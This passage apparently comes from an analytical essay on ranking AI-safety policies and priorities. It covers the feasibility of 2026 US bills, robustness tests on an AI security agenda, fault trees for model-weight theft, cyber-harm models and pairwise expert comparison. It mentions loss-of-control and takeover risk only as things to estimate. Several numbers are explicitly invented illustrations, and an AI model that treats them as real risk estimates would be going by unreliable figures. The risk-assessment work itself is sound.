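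Another weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the danger were spread evenly over the next five years, the delay would remove 30% of the benefit, and the invented 1.25% in the table would fall to about 0.9%. Emergency powers to halt dangerous models would begin almost immediately, which would recover some of that loss. If the danger is concentrated in the next two years, far more would be lost.

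### How incidents and earlier laws change the scores

A feasibility rating can go out of date within months. Roll Call (2026) reported that in June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to the legal research group LawAI, Trahan said she supported the draft partly because of the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. In July the two introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act. Scott Peters, a Democrat who had backed the draft, praised its uniform standards in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte. The revised version leaves stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. Because the revision changed the bill's content and its support, a score for the FRONTIER Act needs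 a date and a version.

Incidents can bring new proposals quickly. In July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill followed a cyber incident involving an OpenAI model. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

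Alarm grew faster than legislation advanced. On the same day as Solender's report, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Raters who see a burst of new bills may overestimate how much the chance of passing one has changed.

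Raters can allow for future incidents by rating feasibility both with and without one. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI incident in the next two years, and a strict bill has a 40% chance of passing if one happens but only 5% if not. Its overall chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 15.5%, about three times the estimate based only on today's politics. Raters should estimate impact in each scenario too, because an incident is more likely if AI is more dangerous than people thought, and the bill's impact may then be higher as well.

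Supporters can use the better odds after an incident only if they have a good bill ready. Drafting it and finding sponsors can take very little work compared with passing it, so it often makes sense to score the drafting and include the 30% chance of an incident in that score.

Some laws matter mainly because of what they make possible later. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development. Measuring progress removes hardly any risk directly. But the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on capability growth, and nobody can enforce those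 limits without measuring that growth.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the monitoring law directly removes 0.1% of the risk and raises the chance of an effective limit on AI development from 5% to 8%. If the limit would remove 20% of the risk, the law removes another 0.6% in expectation (0.03 × 20%). Six sevenths of the law's benefit comes from making the limit more likely, so a rater who scores only its direct effects will put it near the bottom of the list.

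An early law can also block a later one. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticized a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would prevent stronger regulation. If a strong law would remove 20% of the risk, a weak law that removes 1% but cuts the strong law's chance of passing from 15% to 5% loses 0.1 × 20%, or 2%. The weak law then does harm overall, even though every provision in it may be an improvement.

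Both effects are hard to estimate, but a bill's content gives some indication of which is more likely. The monitoring act would create information that a stricter law needs and leave the question of limits open. A comprehensive law is more likely to let Congress treat the matter as settled, especially if it also overrides the states, as the June draft would have done.

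## Testing a ranking and choosing another method

Recalculating a finished ranking in a few different ways reveals many of the faults described so far. It takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet, which is much less work than replacing the method, so it makes sense to do it first. The ranking in a 2026 agenda for AI security is good for practice because the agenda's appendix gives enough numbers to recalculate it.

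Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked 68 projects. Fourteen experts rated importance from 1 to 5 at a workshop, seven others rated the effort required, and two researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. To match the wording of the scoring guide, the team recoded the importance ratings 1 to 5 as −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. They also calculated

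cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

and published a top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness.

### Six tests for a finished ranking

The first test is to change the coding, because that needs no new data. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranks first for importance, with an average of 46.89. Confidential computing ranks fourth, with 42.73. For each area, only one set of answers fits the published average and standard deviation. Nine experts rated the deterrence strategy and gave four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Eleven rated confidential computing and gave four 5s and seven 4s. On the ordinary codes from 1 to 5, confidential computing averages 4.36 and ranks first of the ten areas, while the deterrence strategy averages 4.00 and falls to joint seventh.

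A ranking fails this test when the order changes and nobody can defend one set of codes over the other. Gekker and colleagues can defend their codes, which follow the guide that the raters read. But these codes put the ten areas in order of the share of raters who gave a 5, and it barely matters whether the others gave a 4 or a 2.

The next test is to change one answer by one step. If one expert had given the deterrence strategy a 4 instead of a 5, its average would have dropped to 36.89 and its rank from first to seventh. An item that moves more than a place or two has no secure rank. The test matters most near a cut-off. Here the tenth and eleventh areas are 2 points apart, and one expert's choice between a 4 and a 5 changes either area's score by at least 6 points.

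Defining a factor differently takes more judgment. Gekker and colleagues counted an existing effort only if it aimed specifically at the area and was large enough to make substantial progress, which excluded student projects and papers without an implementation. They also say they couldn't count confidential work in industry and government. An area with no qualifying effort loses half its cost-effectiveness score if a reader counts one they left out. If two reasonable definitions put different items at the top, the ranking depends on the definition, which then needs as much attention as the ratings.

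The next test is to split a category or merge two and see whether the ranking changes. Gekker and colleagues combined three areas about sharing threat intelligence and incident reports into one. The combined area kept the rank of its best part on each list, second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. If they had averaged the three importance scores, it would have ranked fifth for importance. The merger also freed a place in the agenda, which went to government background checks for staff with access to sensitive AI systems, although nothing about background checks had changed. When regrouping brings an item in or pushes one out, readers should look at the items just above and below the cutoff.

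The fifth test compares the ranking with one obtained by asking in a different way. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but 8th among the panel's top concerns. If two rankings of 24 items were unrelated, an item's two ranks would differ by 8 places on average, and the ranks for overreliance differ by 12. Weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation, are near the top of both lists, so the ranking passes the test for them but fails it for overreliance. A failure doesn't show which answer is wrong. The researchers could ask the panellists who chose overreliance what harm they had in mind, then check whether the severity scale covers it.

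The last check is when the experts answered. The Delphi panel's ratings were at least six months old when the study came out in June 2026, and the survey by O'Brien and colleagues is older. A ranking is out of date when a factor has changed by more than the gap between neighbouring items, as neglectedness did when philanthropic funding for AI safety roughly tripled in a year. If raters note beside each rating the fact that would make them change it, someone can check those facts every few months instead of convening the panel again.

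A ranking can pass all six tests and still omit a quantity that nobody asked for or contain a mistake that all the raters share. Either problem calls for another method.

### Separate lists

The simplest alternative is to publish the factors side by side without multiplying them. Among the 20 areas in Gekker and colleagues' detailed table, an online hub of security resources has the highest cost-effectiveness and the lowest importance. The deterrence strategy has the highest importance, but its cost-effectiveness is less than a tenth of the hub's. Irregular, the security company that led the work with RAND, points out in its summary, *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. With two lists, a small charity can see that it could build the hub, and a government can see that only governments can adopt a deterrence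 strategy.

The agenda doesn't fully separate its factors, however, because its cost-effectiveness score includes importance. Dividing each area's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the score's divisor, effort × (existing efforts + 1), which ranges from about 4 for the hub to roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. Importance varies only about fivefold among the 20 areas, so the areas that rank high on cost-effectiveness are mostly small jobs that few others are doing.

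Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies ranked second for cost-effectiveness and eighth for importance, and were the only area in both top tens. The published cost-effectiveness list leaves them out, so a reader who consults only that list will miss them. Irregular sells audits and red-teaming (simulated attacks that test a system's defences), and its researchers helped design the study. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for bias in the method. Publishing the factors also lets outsiders check the method themselves.

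### Removing only what is worse on every factor

One area dominates another if it is at least as good on every factor and better on at least one. Removing dominated areas requires no codes, weights or multiplication. If the factors are the right ones and more of each is better, a dominated area can't be the best choice under any formula.

Only three of the 20 areas survive the test on the two published measures, importance and cost-effectiveness. But a more important area can have higher cost-effectiveness and still take more work. If the test uses importance and the divisor instead, six survive.

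| Area | Importance | Effort × (existing efforts + 1), approximate | Survives on the published measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of security resources | 8.75 | 4 | Yes |
| Incident response playbooks | 11.50 | 12 | No |
| Red-teaming specifications | 18.00 | 14 | No |
| Assessment and auditing protocols | 36.83 | 21 | Yes |
| Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | 230 | No |
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 260 | Yes |

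Public-private partnerships do worse than the deterrence strategy on both published measures, but their divisor is smaller, so a team that can't take on the larger job has a reason to keep them. The test should therefore use the factors themselves, not a score made from them.

Noise in the scores can also cause an area to be removed unfairly. The deterrence strategy dominates sharing threat intelligence with AI companies, but its lead on importance is only 0.14, and one expert's answer can change the score by far more than that. A funder choosing several areas should remove even fewer, because an area that loses only to the best one may be second best. Someone choosing ten areas should remove only those that at least ten others beat on every factor.

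Dominance also rules out fewer options as factors are added. If 76 research areas had unrelated ratings on each factor, about 5 would remain on average with two factors and about 13 with three. Dominance therefore suits a first cut on two or three factors, but it doesn't rank the remaining areas, which still need some other comparison.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries list the ways a system could fail and estimate the probability of each. One of their tools, the event tree, begins with an initial event and follows each safeguard as it works or fails. Suppose thieves obtain a working staff login at an AI company once every two years. An alarm on unusual downloads misses them 20% of the time, and a limit on copying speed fails 10% of the time. They would then steal a model 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century on average.

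A fault tree works in the other direction, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains. It starts from the theft and traces back through AND and OR gates to the smallest sets of failures that would cause it. Suppose 5% of the stolen logins belong to administrators who can switch off both the alarm and the limit. An administrator's login is then enough by itself to allow the theft, and the rate rises to 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) a year, or once in 29 years. A rater who multiplied the two safeguards' failure rates would miss this. A company that saw the tree would probably secure the administrators' accounts first.

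*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) turns the approach into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access for hazards, and trace the path from each hazard to harm in society. They then estimate likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. The workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

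Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network, unlike a power station, can't be divided into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system may fail in ways nobody has included in a diagram. The branches also need a probability that each safeguard works, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the evidence on how well controls work for the most advanced systems "severely limited".

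Bands an order of magnitude wide can't rank risks any more finely than a grid with logarithmic axes. The extra work does produce a record of the path to harm, which shows where a safeguard would do the most and which assumption a critic should challenge. The method is therefore better for examining one system than for ordering a list of policies.

### Models of AI-enabled cyber harm

Cybercrime has records of past losses, so researchers have gone furthest with numbers there. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each estimates a year's losses as

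number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

This is a product of four factors, but all four are real quantities, so the result is in dollars. Suppose 100 gangs each try 20 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The losses are $20 million. If AI raises each factor by half, losses rise to $101 million, about five times as much. A rater who saw four modest increases might well call the overall increase modest.

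Murray and colleagues also avoid several of the faults described in earlier sections. Experts give ranges and estimate each step of an attack assuming the previous step succeeded. Each random draw from the ranges takes all its values from one expert. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general approach, which uses a four-step set of questions for every estimate, meant to reduce overconfidence. In the cyber study, experts gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. An ordinary scoring form could include the same questions.

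The method takes a lot of expert time. For the ransomware model alone, which covers attacks on smaller firms, each expert had to give 50 estimates at least twice, and the process takes weeks or months. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed. For the other eight models, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' predictions of the increase in total losses could differ more than tenfold.

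With AI as of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two, which cover espionage by states and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues partly attribute the decreases to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower ranges than the original data. A narrower range leaves out the rare, enormous losses that raise the mean, so the modelled losses can fall even if AI makes no attack less dangerous. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts find out exactly where they disagree.

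Later models cover more capable AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates that a public AI model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion in additional harm. It repeats the calculation for three levels of existing cybercrime, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and checks whether the result is above a reference level of $1 billion a year. Even if the $67.9 billion estimate were 50 times too high, the harm would still be above that level, so a very rough estimate can be enough for this check.

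GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026) surveyed experts about worms, programs that spread on their own from computer to computer. Their median estimate of the chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled if AI that could help build worms became widely available. But the experts disagreed about which rules for releasing models would reduce the risk most. Estimates like these are much more useful for deciding whether a danger is large enough to act on than for choosing what to do about it.

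Some developers already use quantities in their thresholds. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, and xAI defined a catastrophic misuse event as one causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI once proposed a threshold of doubling attackers' productivity but later dropped it.

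### Estimating the outcome or the project directly

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about this kind of modelling, guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than building a model from many small estimates. That may be right when the experts know the field well and the model has dozens of uncertain parts. Either method can also be used to check the other, as was done for Carlsmith's chain of probabilities. The team behind the post uses a more qualitative approach for loss of control over AI.

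The most useful direct estimate for a funder is marginal cost-effectiveness, which ITN's critics also preferred to ITN. The funder describes one project, its cost, what would happen without it and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and would prevent 0.1% of the estimated $67.9 billion in harm. It would prevent about $68 million in harm, or nearly $7 for every dollar spent. If the true harm is ten times smaller, the measure prevents only 68 cents of harm per dollar and is a bad buy, even though the same error did not change the answer to the threshold question.

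The 0.1% is probably the less reliable of the two numbers, because it depends on how well a control works. But the funder can at least see from the calculation that this is the number to study, and a pilot project might supply it. The funder could not see this from a product of two ratings. Direct estimates take days or weeks per project, so they only make sense for a shortlist.

### Asking experts to compare pairs

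Raters who can't say whether a project deserves a 3 or a 4 can often say which of two projects is better. In a pairwise comparison, each expert sees two items and picks one, and a computer turns the choices into a ranking. The usual model gives each item a strength, so that

chance that experts prefer A to B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If experts prefer A to B three times out of four, A has three times B's strength. Experts choose between items instead of scoring them, so it doesn't matter if they would use a scale differently. But strength measures how consistently experts prefer an item, not how much better it is. If everyone agrees that one policy would save 101 lives and another would save 100, the first gets a far greater strength. The choices also don't give a unit of benefit to compare with a policy's price. There are 2,850 possible pairs for 76 research areas,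 but a well-chosen fraction of them is enough for a ranking.

All of this assumes that experts see the same differences. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this assumption for AI safety research in *TASTE*, a benchmark published in August 2026. Ten safety researchers judged 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers judging each group of three proposals. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and Baig and colleagues derived preferences from the scores. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, others agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

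Researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement across all judgments was 49% afterward, so discussion didn't help in general. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgments about which a researcher felt strongly confident, which were less than a fifth of the total. For the final set of 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments with a gap of at least two points between the scores, and estimated agreement at 77%.

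Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If every pair of proposals had a right answer and researchers made independent mistakes, 53% agreement would mean that each was right about 62% of the time, since 0.62² + 0.38² = 0.53. A majority vote of three researchers would then be right 68% of the time, and a majority vote of nine 78%. Many areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues had only three or four raters. Broad areas may be easier to tell apart than proposals written by the same model, and a commenter on *TASTE* objected that about ten minutes per proposal is too little for a considered opinion. Even so, small gaps between research priorities seem to reflect which experts answered.

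AI models might one day make such comparisons easier to get. The best model in the benchmark, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Claude Fable 5 did better when it used more computation on each pair, which is some reason to try again with later models.

### Do quantitative methods lead to better decisions?

The evidence that probabilities lead to better decisions than scores is weaker than supporters of probabilities usually suggest. In a 2010 review, Hubbard and Dylan Evans argued that the perceived benefits of scoring are probably illusory, drawing on research about ordinal scales, vague probability words and common errors in judging risk. Later work on risk grids found more faults and found no published study showing that grids improve decisions. These findings are strong reasons to distrust scores, but they don't show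 that people who switched to probabilities chose better.

Murray and colleagues point to nuclear power and aviation, which moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment. Those industries also have regulators, mandatory reporting and long records of failures, so it is hard to say how much of their safety comes from quantitative assessment. They can correct an estimate when parts fail more often than expected, but nobody can yet correct an estimate of AI takeover risk in this way.

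The simple scores that beat clinicians' intuition did so where people could check them against outcomes. Probabilities would also do well there, so a method's record of being checked may matter more than whether it produces a score or a probability.

A funder could run a fair test at little cost. Half the reviewers of a grant round would score the proposals, and the other half would estimate the probability that each project delivers its stated result within a year. After a year, the funder would check which group's ranking better matched the results. The test would measure progress rather than risk reduction, but it would provide better evidence than anyone now has for AI priorities.

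### When the error bars are too wide

For some AI risks, even a careful estimate may not help a decision maker. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a discussion of this problem among experts from government, industry and universities, convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They favour numerical estimates where modelling is possible, most likely in cybersecurity, but expect "unacceptably large error bars" for other risks. The possible outcomes of losing control over AI vary too much, and damage to fundamental rights or public information may have no natural quantity to measure.

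A report on attacks on the US power grid, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, considers a catastrophic attack that would black out around 100 million people for about a week. That is 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far, so any estimate of its probability has to be based almost entirely on argument.

For these cases, Caputo and colleagues suggest choosing a few representative scenarios and defining the tiers by how much of each has come true, with the whole scenario as the top tier. Where even that is impossible, they suggest basing the tiers on what the AI system can do. They don't recommend a rough score. This seems right, because a rater who can't estimate a probability within a factor of a thousand doesn't know whether it deserves a 2 or a 4 either, and the score has the same error without error bars to show it.

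The better argument for rough scores is that they are quick. A ministry with three days to comment on a draft list of 40 risks can't model each one or recruit panels. Scoring makes it consider both likelihood and harm for every risk, which is better than discussing only the first five raised in a meeting. Errors in the scores do limited damage if the ministry uses them only to decide what to look at next, and keeps any possible catastrophe on the list whatever its likelihood rating.

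Rough scores can also be based on facts. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) replaces a firm's likelihood and impact ratings with 64 observable factors, such as how much a system does without supervision and how often security incidents have happened. It sums the factors because overlap between them matters less in a sum than in a product. Two assessors are more likely to agree on such facts than on a number from 1 to 5. But a sum can stay high even when a harm is impossible, and agreement on the facts doesn't make the weights right.

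### Which method suits which decision

The time needed is a rough guess in most rows.

| Decision | Method | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a list of a hundred items to thirty | Rough score on logarithmic scales, added, with possible catastrophes kept on the list | An afternoon per rater |
| Cut thirty items to ten | Separate lists, then remove items that at least ten others clearly beat on every factor | A day or two |
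| Choose among projects of similar size and cost | Pairwise comparison with discussion, at least nine raters per pair, and ties where they split | A few days per rater |
| Spend a large sum on one project | Direct estimate of what the money would achieve, as a range | Days to weeks per project |
| Find the weakest safeguard in one AI system | Probabilistic risk assessment | Weeks |
| Decide whether a harm with past records is above a limit | Quantitative model, checked against a direct estimate | Weeks to months |
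| Prepare for a harm with no records or no natural unit | Scenarios with a response agreed for each tier | Weeks, with public consultation |
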